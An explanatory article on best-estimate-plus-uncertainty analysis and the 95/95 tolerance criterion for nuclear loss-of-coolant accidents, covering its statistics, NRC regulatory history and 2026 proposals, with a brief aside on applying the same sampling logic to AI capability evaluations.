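# Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis and the 95/95 criterion in nuclear safety, with its application to AI capability evaluations

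## What a 95/95 safety claim means

Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty (BEPU) analysis is a method of showing by calculation that a nuclear reactor would withstand an accident. Engineers simulate the accident with a realistic computer model, estimate how far off the result could be, and include that uncertainty when they compare the result with a safety limit. They usually apply the 95/95 criterion, which requires them to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible outcomes meet the limit. The method is best known for its use in analyzing loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor's cooling water escapes.

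### The accident and its temperature limit

The fuel in an ordinary water-cooled reactor consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin metal tubes called cladding, usually made of a zirconium alloy. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)* defines a LOCA as an accident in which water escapes through a breach faster than the plant can replace it. Designers must assume this hypothetical accident happens. The federal rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), includes breaks up to the complete severing of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water pouring from both ends.

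The reactor remains dangerous after shutdown because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. Just after a shutdown from full power, this decay heat is about 5 to 6 percent of the reactor's full thermal output, according to Encyclopedia.pub. In a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, that is 150 to 180 megawatts in a core that is losing its water. Every reactor therefore has an emergency core cooling system. This system replaces the lost coolant and keeps it circulating, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *Loss of coolant accident, LOCA*.

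Whether that system works well enough depends largely on the condition of the cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and turns part of the metal to oxide, making the tubes brittle. If they shatter, the core may lose the shape that lets water through. US rules therefore limit the peak cladding temperature (PCT), the highest temperature anywhere on the tubes, to 2200 °F (1204 °C). They also limit oxidation and hydrogen.

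The temperature limit has been disputed. The NRC's *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* denied two petitions from Mark Edward Leyse, who wanted the rules amended in light of experiments on severely damaged fuel. In a petition docketed in 2022, Ralph O. Meyer asked the NRC to drop the criteria for peak temperature and maximum oxidation altogether. The agency's own proposal for new criteria, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, is based on research that found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle. The 2200 °F limit was still in force in July 2026, when the NRC proposed a broad licensing overhaul. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would also address the cooling criteria for more highly enriched fuel.

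Experimenters can't break the main pipe of a working power station to measure how hot the cladding gets, so they use smaller rigs. According to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), these facilities are usually far smaller than a reactor, and most of the tests that simulate the whole accident use electrically heated rods, so they don't test how well a model predicts decay heat or the reaction of cladding with water. Engineers use a computer program, which they call a code, to extend the results to full size. The legal limit therefore applies to a *calculated* temperature, and the safety case has to address how far to trust the calculation.

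### Conservative and best-estimate analysis

The older way to answer that question is conservative analysis. The analyst uses pessimistic models, gives each influential input a pessimistic value (such as high initial power or weak pumps), and accepts the design if the computed temperature is still below the limit. Best-estimate analysis starts from realistic models and inputs. According to the NRC, a best-estimate model should predict the mean of the experimental data, whereas a conservative model would give a bound on them. A realistic estimate could as easily be too low as too high, so it needs to be reported with its uncertainty.

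In an invented example, a conservative run for a plant gives 2,140 °F, which is 60 degrees below the 2,200 °F limit. A single realistic run gives 1,620 °F. The analyst then repeats the realistic calculation ten times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from the ranges and probabilities that the evidence supports, and gets 1,470, 1,530, 1,560, 1,590, 1,610, 1,640, 1,680, 1,720, 1,790 and 1,880 °F. The conservative figure doesn't show how unlikely 2,140 °F is. The ten runs give an idea of the spread, and they suggest that the plant has much more than 60 degrees of margin.

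After years of experiments, the NRC concluded that the pessimistic methods it had prescribed in 1974 gave temperatures much higher than a real accident would produce. Some plants were operating under tighter restrictions than safety required, and engineers were spending their time on analyses whose assumptions they knew to be physically unrealistic.

*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024) explains that a conservative analysis accounts for uncertainty by treating each uncertain input as an interval and using the pessimistic end of it. Nobody knows how pessimistic the combined result is. It may not even be the worst case, because an accident code can respond to its inputs in a strongly nonlinear way, and setting every input to its worst value does not always produce the highest temperature. Best-estimate analyses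 also include some deliberate pessimism. Analysts commonly divide the simulated reactor into cells in a way that biases the result slightly upward, because they have no good way to put a probability distribution on the error that the division causes.

Conservative analysis takes much less computation, often a single run, and is still used. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) reviewed draft NRC guidance that would keep traditional conservative methods for events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years and use best-estimate methods for rarer ones.

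### Why the claim needs two percentages

The highest of the ten realistic runs gave 1,880 °F. An eleventh run might go higher, and another analyst with ten fresh draws would have found a different maximum, so the ten runs do not establish 1,880 °F as a bound.

The temperatures that the code could calculate for one assumed accident can be pictured as an enormous number of tickets in an urn. Each ticket bears one temperature, and likelier temperatures appear on more tickets, according to the probabilities that analysts gave to the inputs. These tickets are the population. They represent calculated outcomes, not real accidents, which are too few to sample. If the hottest 5 percent of the tickets are coloured red, the red tickets begin at the 0.95 quantile of the population, the temperature with 95 percent of outcomes below it. In this example the quantile is 1,930 °F, but the analyst cannot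 see the colours and so does not know its value.

Coverage is the share of the population at or below a stated bound. If the analyst draws some tickets and takes the highest value as the bound, coverage is at least 95 percent whenever at least one of those tickets is red. With ten draws, the chance that none is red is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so about six analysts in ten would report a bound that is too low, as the one who reported 1,880 °F did. Confidence is the share of repeated analyses in which the method gives a bound with the required coverage. It is about 40 percent with ten draws, rises with the number of draws, and passes 95 percent at 59.

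So the first 95 describes what is in the urn and the second describes the luck of the draw. A bound that comes with both, calculated from a sample, is a tolerance limit. In symbols, with Y for the temperature, S for the random sample and U(S) for the bound computed from it, the definition in Mendizábal Sanz reads:

Pr_S { Pr_Y [ Y ≤ U(S) ] ≥ 0.95 } ≥ 0.95

The inner probability is the coverage. The outer probability, taken over all the samples the analyst might have drawn, is the confidence. A design meets the 95/95 criterion when U(S) is below the regulatory limit, here 2200 °F.

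A tolerance limit is easy to confuse with a confidence interval. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Any Data Nonparametric*, a statistical software manual, explains that a confidence interval usually concerns a parameter such as the mean, while a tolerance interval concerns a proportion of the whole distribution. The ten runs above have a mean of 1,647 °F. With thousands of runs, the analyst could estimate the population's mean to within a degree, but that estimate would not describe the hot tail, where the cladding fails.

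More runs reduce the uncertainty from sampling but not the spread of the population, which comes from the uncertain inputs. If analysts could run a code as many times as they liked, they would know the 0.95 quantile almost exactly and would need only one percentage to state the claim. Accident codes generally take too long to run for that.

Quality control applies the same reasoning to batches of physical objects. Savannah River National Laboratory drew up sampling plans for a population of 1,066 canisters so that it could state with high confidence that fewer than some number D were unacceptable but undetected. Coverage of 95 percent would allow at most 53 such canisters. *Statistical Methods Handbook for Advanced Gas Reactor Fuel Materials* (Einerson, 2005) gives methods for deciding from random samples, again with a specified confidence, whether to accept fuel kernels and coated particles.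 Inspectors could in principle find out exactly how many items in a batch are unacceptable by examining every one.

People who evaluate AI systems face a problem much like the urn example. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts, and the evaluator wants to report that it cannot do the task. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would also fail all ten about 60 percent of the time. Long tasks and expert graders make trials expensive, so results often rest on a handful of them. "No successes in ten" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which success rate it rules out and with what confidence. A 95/95-style rule would require both figures. The calculation treats repeated trials of an AI model like draws from an urn, an assumption that may not hold.

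### Common misreadings

A 95/95 claim applies only once an accident has happened, and to a severe version of it, so it does not mean that the reactor is 95 percent safe. Mendizábal Sanz notes that analysts search for the break size and position that give the highest temperature, rather than drawing them at random along with the other inputs. They also assume the most harmful single failure in the safety systems. If an accident occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and exceeds the limit in 5 percent of cases, the limit would be exceeded once in 200,000 reactor-years, and regulators set the limit with some margin below the point of damage. The 95/95 figure also leaves out some dangers. According to the NRC, calculational uncertainty in small-break accidents matters much less than whether the equipment is available and whether the operators recognise what is happening.

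The second 95 is the success rate of the method over many repetitions, not the probability that one particular bound is right. Suppose that two teams analyse the invented plant, each with a valid 95/95 method, and that one reports 2,010 °F and the other 1,915 °F. The true 0.95 quantile is 1,930 °F, so the first bound has the required coverage and the second does not. Both bounds are now fixed, so neither has a 95 percent chance of being right. The second team was unlucky in its sample. To attach a probability to one finished bound, an analyst needs Bayesian statistics, which starts with a stated prior belief about the unknown quantity and updates it with the sample.

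The second team's bad luck does no harm here, because 1,915 and 1,930 °F are both far below 2,200 °F and the plant meets the requirement. Such an error is harmful when it lets a plant pass whose true quantile is above 2,200 °F. Mendizábal Sanz therefore treats the criterion as a statistical test in which the default assumption is that the plant fails the requirement. A plant that does fail it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

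Some people multiply the two figures and get about 90 percent, which is only a minimum for the probability that the next outcome will fall below the bound. A bound with at least 95 percent coverage in at least 95 percent of analyses gives a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent. This minimum assumes that every successful bound covers exactly 95 percent of outcomes and every failed one covers none. The real figure is much higher. If the bound is the highest of 59 random draws and we make one more, each of the 60 is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one stays below the bound with a probability of 59/60, or 98.3 percent.

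A regulator could ask for one combined probability of this sort. Mendizábal Sanz considers the option but prefers to keep the two separate, mainly because the separate form is generally stricter at the same level. In the urn example, nineteen draws are enough for a combined 95 percent, since the twentieth ticket then has a 19 in 20 chance of being lower than the highest so far. But the chance that nineteen draws include a red ticket is only 62 percent, so more than a third of the analysts who relied on that rule would report a bound with less than 95 percent coverage.

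## Establishing what the regulator requires

The US rule on loss-of-coolant accidents requires "a high level of probability" but gives no figure. The first 95 in the 95/95 criterion comes from a guide that companies don't have to follow, and the second became usual as NRC staff approved companies' methods one at a time. Anyone who wants to copy the criterion needs to know which parts the regulator argued for and which it took from earlier practice.

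### The wording of the rule

Section 50.46 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.46, governs emergency core cooling. A plant's owner must calculate the cooling system's performance with an "acceptable evaluation model". An evaluation model includes the computer code, the assumptions, the input values and the procedure for handling the output, so two companies that run the same code with different inputs have different evaluation models.

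The regulation, as published in the eCFR, requires a model that realistically describes how the reactor behaves in the accident. The analyst must compare the model with experiments and estimate the uncertainty of the result by identifying and assessing the uncertainties in the method and inputs. When the analyst compares the result with the limits, there must be "a high level of probability that the criteria would not be exceeded". The quoted sentence does not mention confidence or define the set of outcomes over which to calculate the probability.

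The temperature limit is one of five criteria. Oxidation may not exceed 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1 percent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it. The last two criteria have no numerical limit, so an analyst has to decide what to measure before assigning a probability to them.

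The rule is much more exact about changes to a model. A correction or revision is significant if it moves the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50 °F. The company must then tell the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. It must report smaller changes at least once a year. Changes add up without regard to sign, so corrections of +30 °F and −30 °F together count as 60 °F and are significant, even though the calculated temperature ends up where it started.

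The rule also allows a company to skip the uncertainty analysis by using a model that follows Appendix K, a separate list of required and acceptable features. For example, Appendix K requires the analyst to assume 20 percent more decay heat than a 1971 industry standard predicts. The requirement for a high level of probability applies only to realistic models. A company using Appendix K compares its calculated temperature directly with 2200 °F and relies on the required conservative assumptions instead of a statement of uncertainty.

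### From prescribed pessimism to realistic models

Appendix K was originally the only route. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued it together with section 50.46 in January 1974, after long hearings. The commission explained its limits on cladding temperature and oxidation in a 1973 opinion, which the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* quotes. It wanted the cladding to stay intact enough to hold the fuel pellets in their separate rods. It was concerned that swollen cladding would block the water channels and that pellets would fall into a heap that water couldn't easily cool. It thought the limits would prevent both, so the separate requirement for a coolable core was superfluous, but it kept that requirement as a statement of the basic aim.

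The pessimistic features of Appendix K made up for gaps in the data of the early 1970s. Within a few years, the NRC's staff wanted to know how much certainty these features provided. According to the NRC's *Item C-4*, a list of technical tasks from June 1978 included a statistical assessment of how certain the 2200 °F limit was.

That work led to an interim policy. In SECY-83-472, a paper dated November 17, 1983, the staff told the commissioners that it would let companies use statistical uncertainty analysis to justify relaxing their models. Companies had asked for this to ease their operating restrictions. The staff could not waive the pessimistic features that Appendix K legally required, so the resulting models were hybrids that kept those features but could be realistic in many other places. The staff accepted them as a way of meeting the existing rule while it prepared a new one.

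The NRC's new rule, published on September 16, 1988, made realistic analysis the main route and Appendix K the alternative. By then the agency was already using realistic calculations for almost all its other reactor safety questions, including what happens if a reactor fails to shut down during a disturbance. The NRC called the loss-of-coolant accident one of the last major issues it still treated prescriptively. The same amendment introduced the requirement to quantify uncertainty, which was meant to keep "an appropriate degree of conservatism" once companies could drop the prescribed pessimistic assumptions.

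Because the rule requires "a high level of probability" rather than a fixed percentage, the agency's staff could set the number in guidance. A percentage in the rule would have bound the staff as well as the companies, and changing it would have required another rulemaking.

### The reason for 95 percent

The number appeared eight months later, in Regulatory Guide 1.157 of May 1989. A regulatory guide describes methods that NRC staff will accept. A company may propose a different method if it can justify that method, and a company that follows the guide must still show that the method suits its plant.

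In the guide, the NRC accepted a 95 percent probability level as meeting the rule's requirement, "primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice" in regulatory matters involving heat and fluid flow. The agency had already accepted 95 percent for many other quantities, most notably the departure from nucleate boiling ratio. When water boils on a fuel rod, bubbles normally carry the heat away. If the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, which insulates the metal and makes its temperature jump. The ratio is the heat flow at which this would happen divided by the actual heat flow.

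This is an argument from precedent. The NRC did not calculate what harm would follow if 5 percent of outcomes exceeded the limit, or compare that harm with the burden of demanding 99 percent. Its treatment of small pipe breaks also suggests that it did not derive the level from risk. Small breaks are more likely than large ones, so a level derived from risk might well be stricter for them. The NRC applied 95 percent to both, reasoning that equipment and operators dominate the risk from small breaks.

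Precedent is still a reasonable basis for the 95 percent figure as one part of a system that also relies on the rarity of the accident, the assumed equipment failure and the margin in the limit. A regulator who adopted the figure without those other protections would have only part of the NRC's case for it.

The guide also allows the analyst to evaluate the 95 percent level for the worst break alone, after showing that that break's uncertainty covers the uncertainty for the others. Large and small breaks may need separate evaluations, because the reactor behaves so differently in each.

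### Why the guide needed only one percentage

The basic method in Regulatory Guide 1.157 doesn't require a confidence level. The analyst chooses a statistical distribution for the peak cladding temperature and checks the choice against engineering data. The analyst then estimates the distribution's parameters, such as its mean and standard deviation, and treats the estimates as the true values. This leaves no sampling error to account for, so a single percentage is enough.

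The NRC recognised that this assumption was generous and allowed for it with a margin. In a normal distribution, 95 percent of outcomes lie below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. An analyst who has justified a normal distribution can use two standard deviations instead, and the NRC treats the difference as an allowance for uncertainty about the distribution. Under the guide, more detailed treatments of that uncertainty may need confidence levels, and analysts are expected to choose the distribution more carefully as the result approaches 2200 °F.

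The ten runs of the invented plant have a mean of 1,647 °F and a standard deviation of 124 °F. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution and treats both estimates as exact, the 95 percent point is 1,851 °F. Adding two standard deviations to the mean gives 1,895 °F. Both bounds are too low, because the true 0.95 quantile in that example was 1,930 °F. To claim 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence from ten runs, the analyst must add 2.91 standard deviations, according to the standard tables for a normal distribution, which gives 2,008 °F.

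| Method applied to the ten runs | Standard deviations above the mean | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent point, estimates taken as true | 1.645 | 1,851 °F |
| Allowance in Regulatory Guide 1.157 | 2 | 1,895 °F |
| 95/95 tolerance limit for a normal distribution | 2.91 | 2,008 °F |

The allowance of two standard deviations is the same for any number of runs. If the temperatures followed a normal distribution, it would be enough for a 95/95 claim with about 70 runs, but it is much too small with ten. The guide was not written for ten random runs, and the NRC expected analysts to bring in experimental data and engineering judgement. Still, the guide's method does not increase the allowance when the sample is small, as a required confidence level would.

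### How the second percentage became accepted

Vendors, the companies that design reactors and fuel, usually describe a new method in a topical report. NRC staff review the report once and write a safety evaluation. Individual plants can then use the approved method without justifying it again in full. These approvals don't change the law, but each one shows other companies what the staff will accept.

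In 1996 the NRC approved Westinghouse's first fully realistic method for large breaks, which estimated a 95th-percentile temperature. It approximated the accident code with simpler formulas that the analyst could evaluate as many times as necessary. In 2003 the NRC approved a Framatome method that varied the uncertain inputs at random and ran the code itself a limited number of times, and in 2004 it approved a similar method from Westinghouse. Both newer methods stated their results at 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence.

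The wording changed because the method changed. The simpler formulas of 1996 left almost no sampling error to report, but several dozen runs of a slow code leave enough to require a confidence level. The two percentages and the rank of the result used as the bound determine how many runs are needed.

The NRC did not update its written guidance to reflect what it had learned from approving new methods. In the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2013), the staff noted that Regulatory Guide 1.157 lacked newer data and that a revision should include lessons from reviewing topical reports on large breaks. A revised version of the Framatome method, by then owned by AREVA, was still under review. The staff estimated that rewriting the guide would take 300 hours and saw no significant harm in waiting, so it postponed the work. Twenty-four years after the guide appeared, a newcomer had to read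 the approvals as well as the guide to learn what a modern application should contain.

The 95/95 criterion is therefore an accepted practice that carries considerable weight but is not legally binding. A company could propose a different statistical basis, since the rule requires only a high level of probability and the guide allows other methods. It would then have to persuade reviewers, who could compare its proposal with earlier approvals based on 95/95.

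### Texts that state both percentages

The NRC did put both figures into a different rule, 10 CFR 50.68, which covers the storage of nuclear fuel, where the danger is an accidental chain reaction. Analysts measure how close the fuel is to a chain reaction with the effective multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If the factor is below 1, a chain reaction dies out.

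If the owner of a spent fuel pool takes no credit for the neutron-absorbing boron dissolved in the water, the factor must not exceed 0.95 in unborated water, "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level". An owner who does take credit for the boron must meet the 0.95 limit with borated water and also show that the factor stays below 1 if the boron is absent, both at the same probability and confidence level. The 0.95 limit sets a safety margin of 5 percent below a self-sustaining reaction and is unrelated to the two 95 percent figures.

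NRC guidance uses the same pair in two other places. One is the Standard Review Plan, which staff use to examine applications. For the boiling problem that served as the precedent for Regulatory Guide 1.157, the plan calls for 95 percent probability at a 95 percent confidence level that the hottest rod will not lose normal boiling during ordinary operation or expected disturbances. The practice that the NRC cited in 1989 therefore already had both percentages, but the guide included only the first.

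The 1999 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.105 covers setpoints, the instrument readings at which a protection system acts automatically. An instrument may drift or read slightly wrong, so engineers place the setpoint some distance from the limit it protects. The guide accepts a 95/95 tolerance limit for the uncertainties that determine this distance. These uncertainties are largely measurement errors that technicians can observe in real instruments, so the 95/95 criterion rests on stronger evidence here than in an accident analysis, where it applies to calculated outcomes.

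Rules and guidance outside the United States are similar. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes recommendations that its member states are not bound to adopt. Its 2019 guide, SSG-2 (Rev. 1), presents realistic analysis with quantified uncertainty as one option, alongside approaches that keep conservative codes or conservative inputs. The agency treats a 95 percent level as common practice but leaves national regulators free to choose another. Germany's safety requirements for nuclear power plants are more specific. They set minimums of 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence when analysts determine the uncertainty statistically.

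### The proposals of 2026

The US rules may soon change. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise all its regulations, and on July 1, 2026 the agency announced a large package of proposed amendments for reactors. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). Four parts of the proposal concern safety analysis.

The first would sort accidents by how often their initiating events occur, using a threshold of once in 10,000 reactor-years. Events at least that frequent would belong to the design basis, the set of events a plant's safety equipment must handle. Rarer events, down to once in a million reactor-years, would go into a second category. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the draft guidance applies these thresholds to the upper 95 percent confidence bound on an event's frequency. Suppose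 analysts estimate that an event occurs once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of once in 5,000. The estimate alone would put the event in the rarer category, but the upper bound keeps it in the design basis.

This 95 percent describes uncertainty about how often accidents start and is not directly related to the coverage of a temperature bound. For the rarer category, analysts would have to evaluate the key uncertainties and look for cliff-edge effects, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. The committee's summary of the draft guidance gives no coverage or confidence figure for that evaluation.

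The second part concerns who approves a change of method. Under the current rule on plant changes, 10 CFR 50.59, a company generally needs a license amendment before it departs from the analytical method described in its safety report. It can change the method without an amendment if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. A more accurate model that predicts a noticeably lower temperature fails the first test, even if the old model was wrong.

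The proposed section 50.221 would let a company set up a program for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that the code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks the results against experiments. Once the NRC had approved the program for a particular method, the company could make changes within the program without asking again. The NRC would judge how a company decides that a model is credible, instead of judging each model. It cites similar moves by the US Food and Drug Administration and the aviation industry. The rigour of the checks would depend on the risk. The NRC's explanation of the new section sets no coverage or confidence level.

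The NRC and its advisers disagree about who would benefit from the program. The NRC expects it to be especially useful for new reactor designs, whose developers start with little experimental data and could update their models as operating results came in. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thinks that established vendors would find the program attractive and that developers of advanced reactors might struggle with it because they lack operating experience. The committee's argument is stronger at first licensing, because a company can't yet validate its model against operating data. The NRC's argument becomes stronger after a few years of operation.

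Third, companies could propose their own risk-informed acceptance criteria in place of existing ones. Today a company usually needs an exemption to depart from a criterion, and exemptions require special circumstances. Under the proposal, it would instead have to show the same level of safety, according to the NRC's slides for an August public meeting, *Executive Order 14300* (2026). The option would apply to acceptance criteria throughout the main licensing regulations, presumably including the cladding temperature limit.

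The fourth part deals with more highly enriched fuel, and would amend the rules on core cooling (section 50.46 and Appendix K) and fuel storage (section 50.68). One concern is that heavily used fuel pellets can break into fragments and escape through burst cladding. The people who wrote the 1974 rule did not know about this danger, and fuel then did not stay in the reactor long enough to make it likely.

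The committee generally supported the package but warned that its breadth and the speed of the work could produce contradictions. It pointed out that the new term "design basis event" does not match how other NRC documents use similar terms. It asked the staff to look for such problems during the comment period.

All four parts belong to a proposed rule that the NRC published on July 16, 2026, with comments open until August 31. The NRC estimated that it would publish a final rule in December 2026. Other changes under the same executive order are already final and are easy to mistake for this one. In October the NRC finalised a rule that helps applicants reuse evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency as calling it "the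 first major change to NRC reactor regulations" under the order, which implies that the larger package was still a proposal then. The NRC also said that the October rule does not change the underlying safety requirements.

Another final rule, published on November 3, changes the deadlines and procedures for the NRC's contested licensing hearings. It applies to proceedings announced on or after December 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Neither final rule replaces the phrase "a high level of probability". Anyone preparing an analysis at the end of 2026 should check the Federal Register for a final version of the July package, which may differ from the proposal.

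## Building the calculation and describing its uncertainties

To show that companies could meet the 1988 rule, the NRC and its contractors developed a procedure called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) and tried it on a typical plant. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) set out its fourteen steps in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1*. They wanted outsiders to be able to retrace every judgement and NRC staff to be able to use the procedure when auditing companies' submissions. Most of the steps determine which temperatures the calculation can produce, and only the last few involve statistics.

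### Choosing the accident, the phenomena and the code

An analyst begins by specifying one accident in one plant, because a code may model some accidents well and others badly. The CSAU team chose a large break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that carry water back to the reactor vessel, at a Westinghouse plant with four cooling loops. The team bounded only the peak cladding temperature. That was enough as long as the bound stayed below the temperature at which cladding starts to react with steam, because the limits on oxidation and hydrogen would then also be met.

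In the first stage of such an accident, the blowdown, water flashes to steam and rushes out of the break, and the cladding temperature reaches an early peak. The temperature can peak again during the reflood, when emergency water rises through the core.

Far more physical processes occur in these stages than anyone can practically quantify, so the team listed them for each part of the plant and had experts rank them by their effect on the peak temperature. Engineers call the result a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). Six phenomena ranked highest, two of which keep emergency water away from the fuel. In bypass, steam sweeps the water around the core and out through the break. In steam binding, the pressure of steam above the core holds back the rising water. The other four were the flow through the break, the heat stored in the fuel, the behaviour of the pumps when steam mixes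 with the water, and the effect of gases that don't condense, such as nitrogen.

The team then froze the code, version 14.3 of TRAC-PF1/MOD1, so that nobody could change it until the analysis was finished. A correction halfway through could have made earlier tests irrelevant to the version that produced the final answer. When the team compared the code's documentation with the ranking, they found that TRAC had no model for dissolved nitrogen, so they had to allow for it separately.

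### Comparing the code with experiments

Two kinds of experiment help show how accurate a code is. A separate-effects test isolates one process, such as the flow of emergency water down the side of the vessel. An integral test reproduces the whole accident in a small copy of the reactor system. For both, analysts should divide the simulated test rig into cells the same way they divide the simulated plant, because the division affects the result.

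The team's work on bypass shows why the size of the rig matters. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared TRAC with tests at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths, one-fifth and full scale. TRAC predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel at the smaller scales and too little at full scale. An analyst who had only the small-rig results would have concluded that the code overestimated cooling, when it actually underestimated cooling for a real plant.

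CSAU uses integral tests to check the trend and size of an uncertainty that is calculated by other means. These tests show how far a code's predicted peak temperature was from the real one in a small rig, but Boyack and colleagues warn that this error doesn't transfer directly to a full-size plant.

### Giving each input a range and a distribution

Some uncertain inputs describe the plant, such as its power when the pipe breaks, and others describe its materials. The rest are multipliers on the code's formulas. For example, a multiplier of 1.1 on a heat transfer formula makes the simulated coolant remove heat 10 percent more readily than the formula predicts.

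The ranges below come from BEMUSE, an international comparison of uncertainty methods that ran from 2004 to 2010. They cover six of the twenty inputs on a common list that French, German and Spanish teams drew up for a simulated accident at the Zion plant in the United States (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *BEMUSE Phase VI Report*, 2011).

| Input | Range around the best estimate | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
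| Reactor power before the accident | ±2 percent | Normal |
| Heat production after shutdown | ±8 percent | Normal |
| Thermal conductivity of the fuel | ±10 percent, or ±20 percent when very hot | Normal |
| Width of the gap between pellet and cladding | ±20 percent | Normal |
| Pressure in the containment building | ±15 percent | Uniform |
| Friction in the pipe from the emergency water tanks | Half to double | Log-normal |

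In a normal distribution, values near the best estimate are the most likely. In a uniform distribution, every value in the range is equally likely. A log-normal distribution suits a quantity that is as likely to be half its estimated value as double it.

The common list left out multipliers on the codes' physical formulas, which are the hardest inputs to judge. Nobody can measure a multiplier directly, so analysts infer it from the mismatch between code and experiment. BEMUSE participants used expert judgement when they had no data, and often when they had no time for a detailed study. Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh (2013), in *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty in Complex Best Estimate Safety*, conclude that quantifying the uncertainty of a code's models will rest mainly on expert judgement, because so much of the evidence comes from scaled-down rigs.

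The width of a range seems to matter more than the shape of the distribution. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, tested this on one of its BEMUSE analyses. When it replaced its normal and log-normal distributions with flat ones over a somewhat narrower range, the upper bound on the first temperature peak rose by 54 °F (30 K). When it kept the original shapes and cut off more of their tails, the bound fell by 27 °F. Both changes are small compared with the differences between participants.

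Analysts also have to consider whether inputs vary together. If two multipliers come from the same experiment, an error in that experiment affects both. Treating them as independent would understate the chance that both are wrong in the same direction.

### The response surface and the demonstration of 1988

Once the inputs have distributions, an analyst could run the code thousands of times with values drawn at random from them. In 1988 that would have taken far too long, so the CSAU team fitted a response surface, a simple formula that approximates the code's output over the range of the inputs.

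The formula for the blowdown peak had seven inputs, including the fuel's conductivity, the conductance of the gap and the flow through the break. The team ran TRAC with chosen combinations of input values and calculated 184 peak temperatures, 22 from changing one input, 98 from changing two, 57 from changing three and 7 from changing four. They fitted polynomials to these points. They then drew 50,000 random sets of inputs, used the polynomial to compute a temperature for each, and took the mean and 95th percentile of the results. They gave every input a uniform distribution because they found no evidence in the literature for any particular shape.

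The polynomials left out some effects because data were lacking or the calculations would have cost too much. The team estimated these effects separately with bounding calculations and added the estimates at the end.

| Temperature peak | Mean | 95 percent value | Separate allowances | Total at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowdown | 1,162 °F | 1,447 °F | +110 °F | 1,557 °F |
| First reflood peak | 978 °F | 1,399 °F | +84 °F | 1,483 °F |
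| Second reflood peak | 758 °F | 1,336 °F | +236 °F | 1,572 °F |

The highest total, 1,572 °F, is 628 °F below the legal limit. It belongs to the second reflood peak, which had the lowest 95 percent value before the team added allowances of 160 °F for a heat transfer formula that TRAC's programmers had implemented wrongly and 106 °F for poor modelling of steam binding. Better programming and better models could remove both allowances. The team also subtracted 34 °F from both reflood peaks for bypass, in line with the full-scale tests.

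The final figure therefore combines a statistical treatment of the inputs in the polynomial with allowances that shift the result by fixed amounts and have no assigned probability. The 50,000 draws also don't test how well the polynomial approximates TRAC. If the polynomial misses a sudden jump in temperature between two of the fitted points, taking more draws won't correct the error.

### Sampling every input at once

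In 1994 the German safety organisation GRS proposed a method that does not use the polynomial. Analysts give every uncertain input a distribution, draw a random value from each, run the accident code with those values, and repeat with new draws. Wilks' formula gives the number of runs needed for the required coverage and confidence.

That number doesn't depend on how many inputs there are. Each run is a random draw with a 5 percent chance of being among the hottest 5 percent of possible results, however many inputs the analyst varies. A response surface, by contrast, needs more runs with every added input, because fitting a polynomial takes at least as many runs as it has coefficients. A polynomial with all its squared terms and products of two inputs has 36 coefficients for seven inputs and 1,326 for fifty.

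This changes the purpose of the expert ranking. The CSAU team had to keep the number of inputs below ten, so their analysis would have left out any effect that the experts wrongly ranked low. With the GRS method, analysts can keep every input that might matter, then find out which ones did by checking how closely each correlates with the calculated temperature. They can also treat the choice between rival formulas as an uncertain input. Pourgol-Mohamad and colleagues describe an analysis in which GRS chose at random among three formulas for the heat flow at which normal boiling breaks down, weighting each formula by its credibility.

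Each extra input still adds work, because someone has to justify its distribution. The correlations used to rank the inputs also become unreliable when there are few runs. With fifty inputs and sixty runs, some inputs will rise and fall together by chance, and one may appear important only because it moved with another. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore recommends more runs than inputs if analysts want to rank the inputs as well as bound the output.

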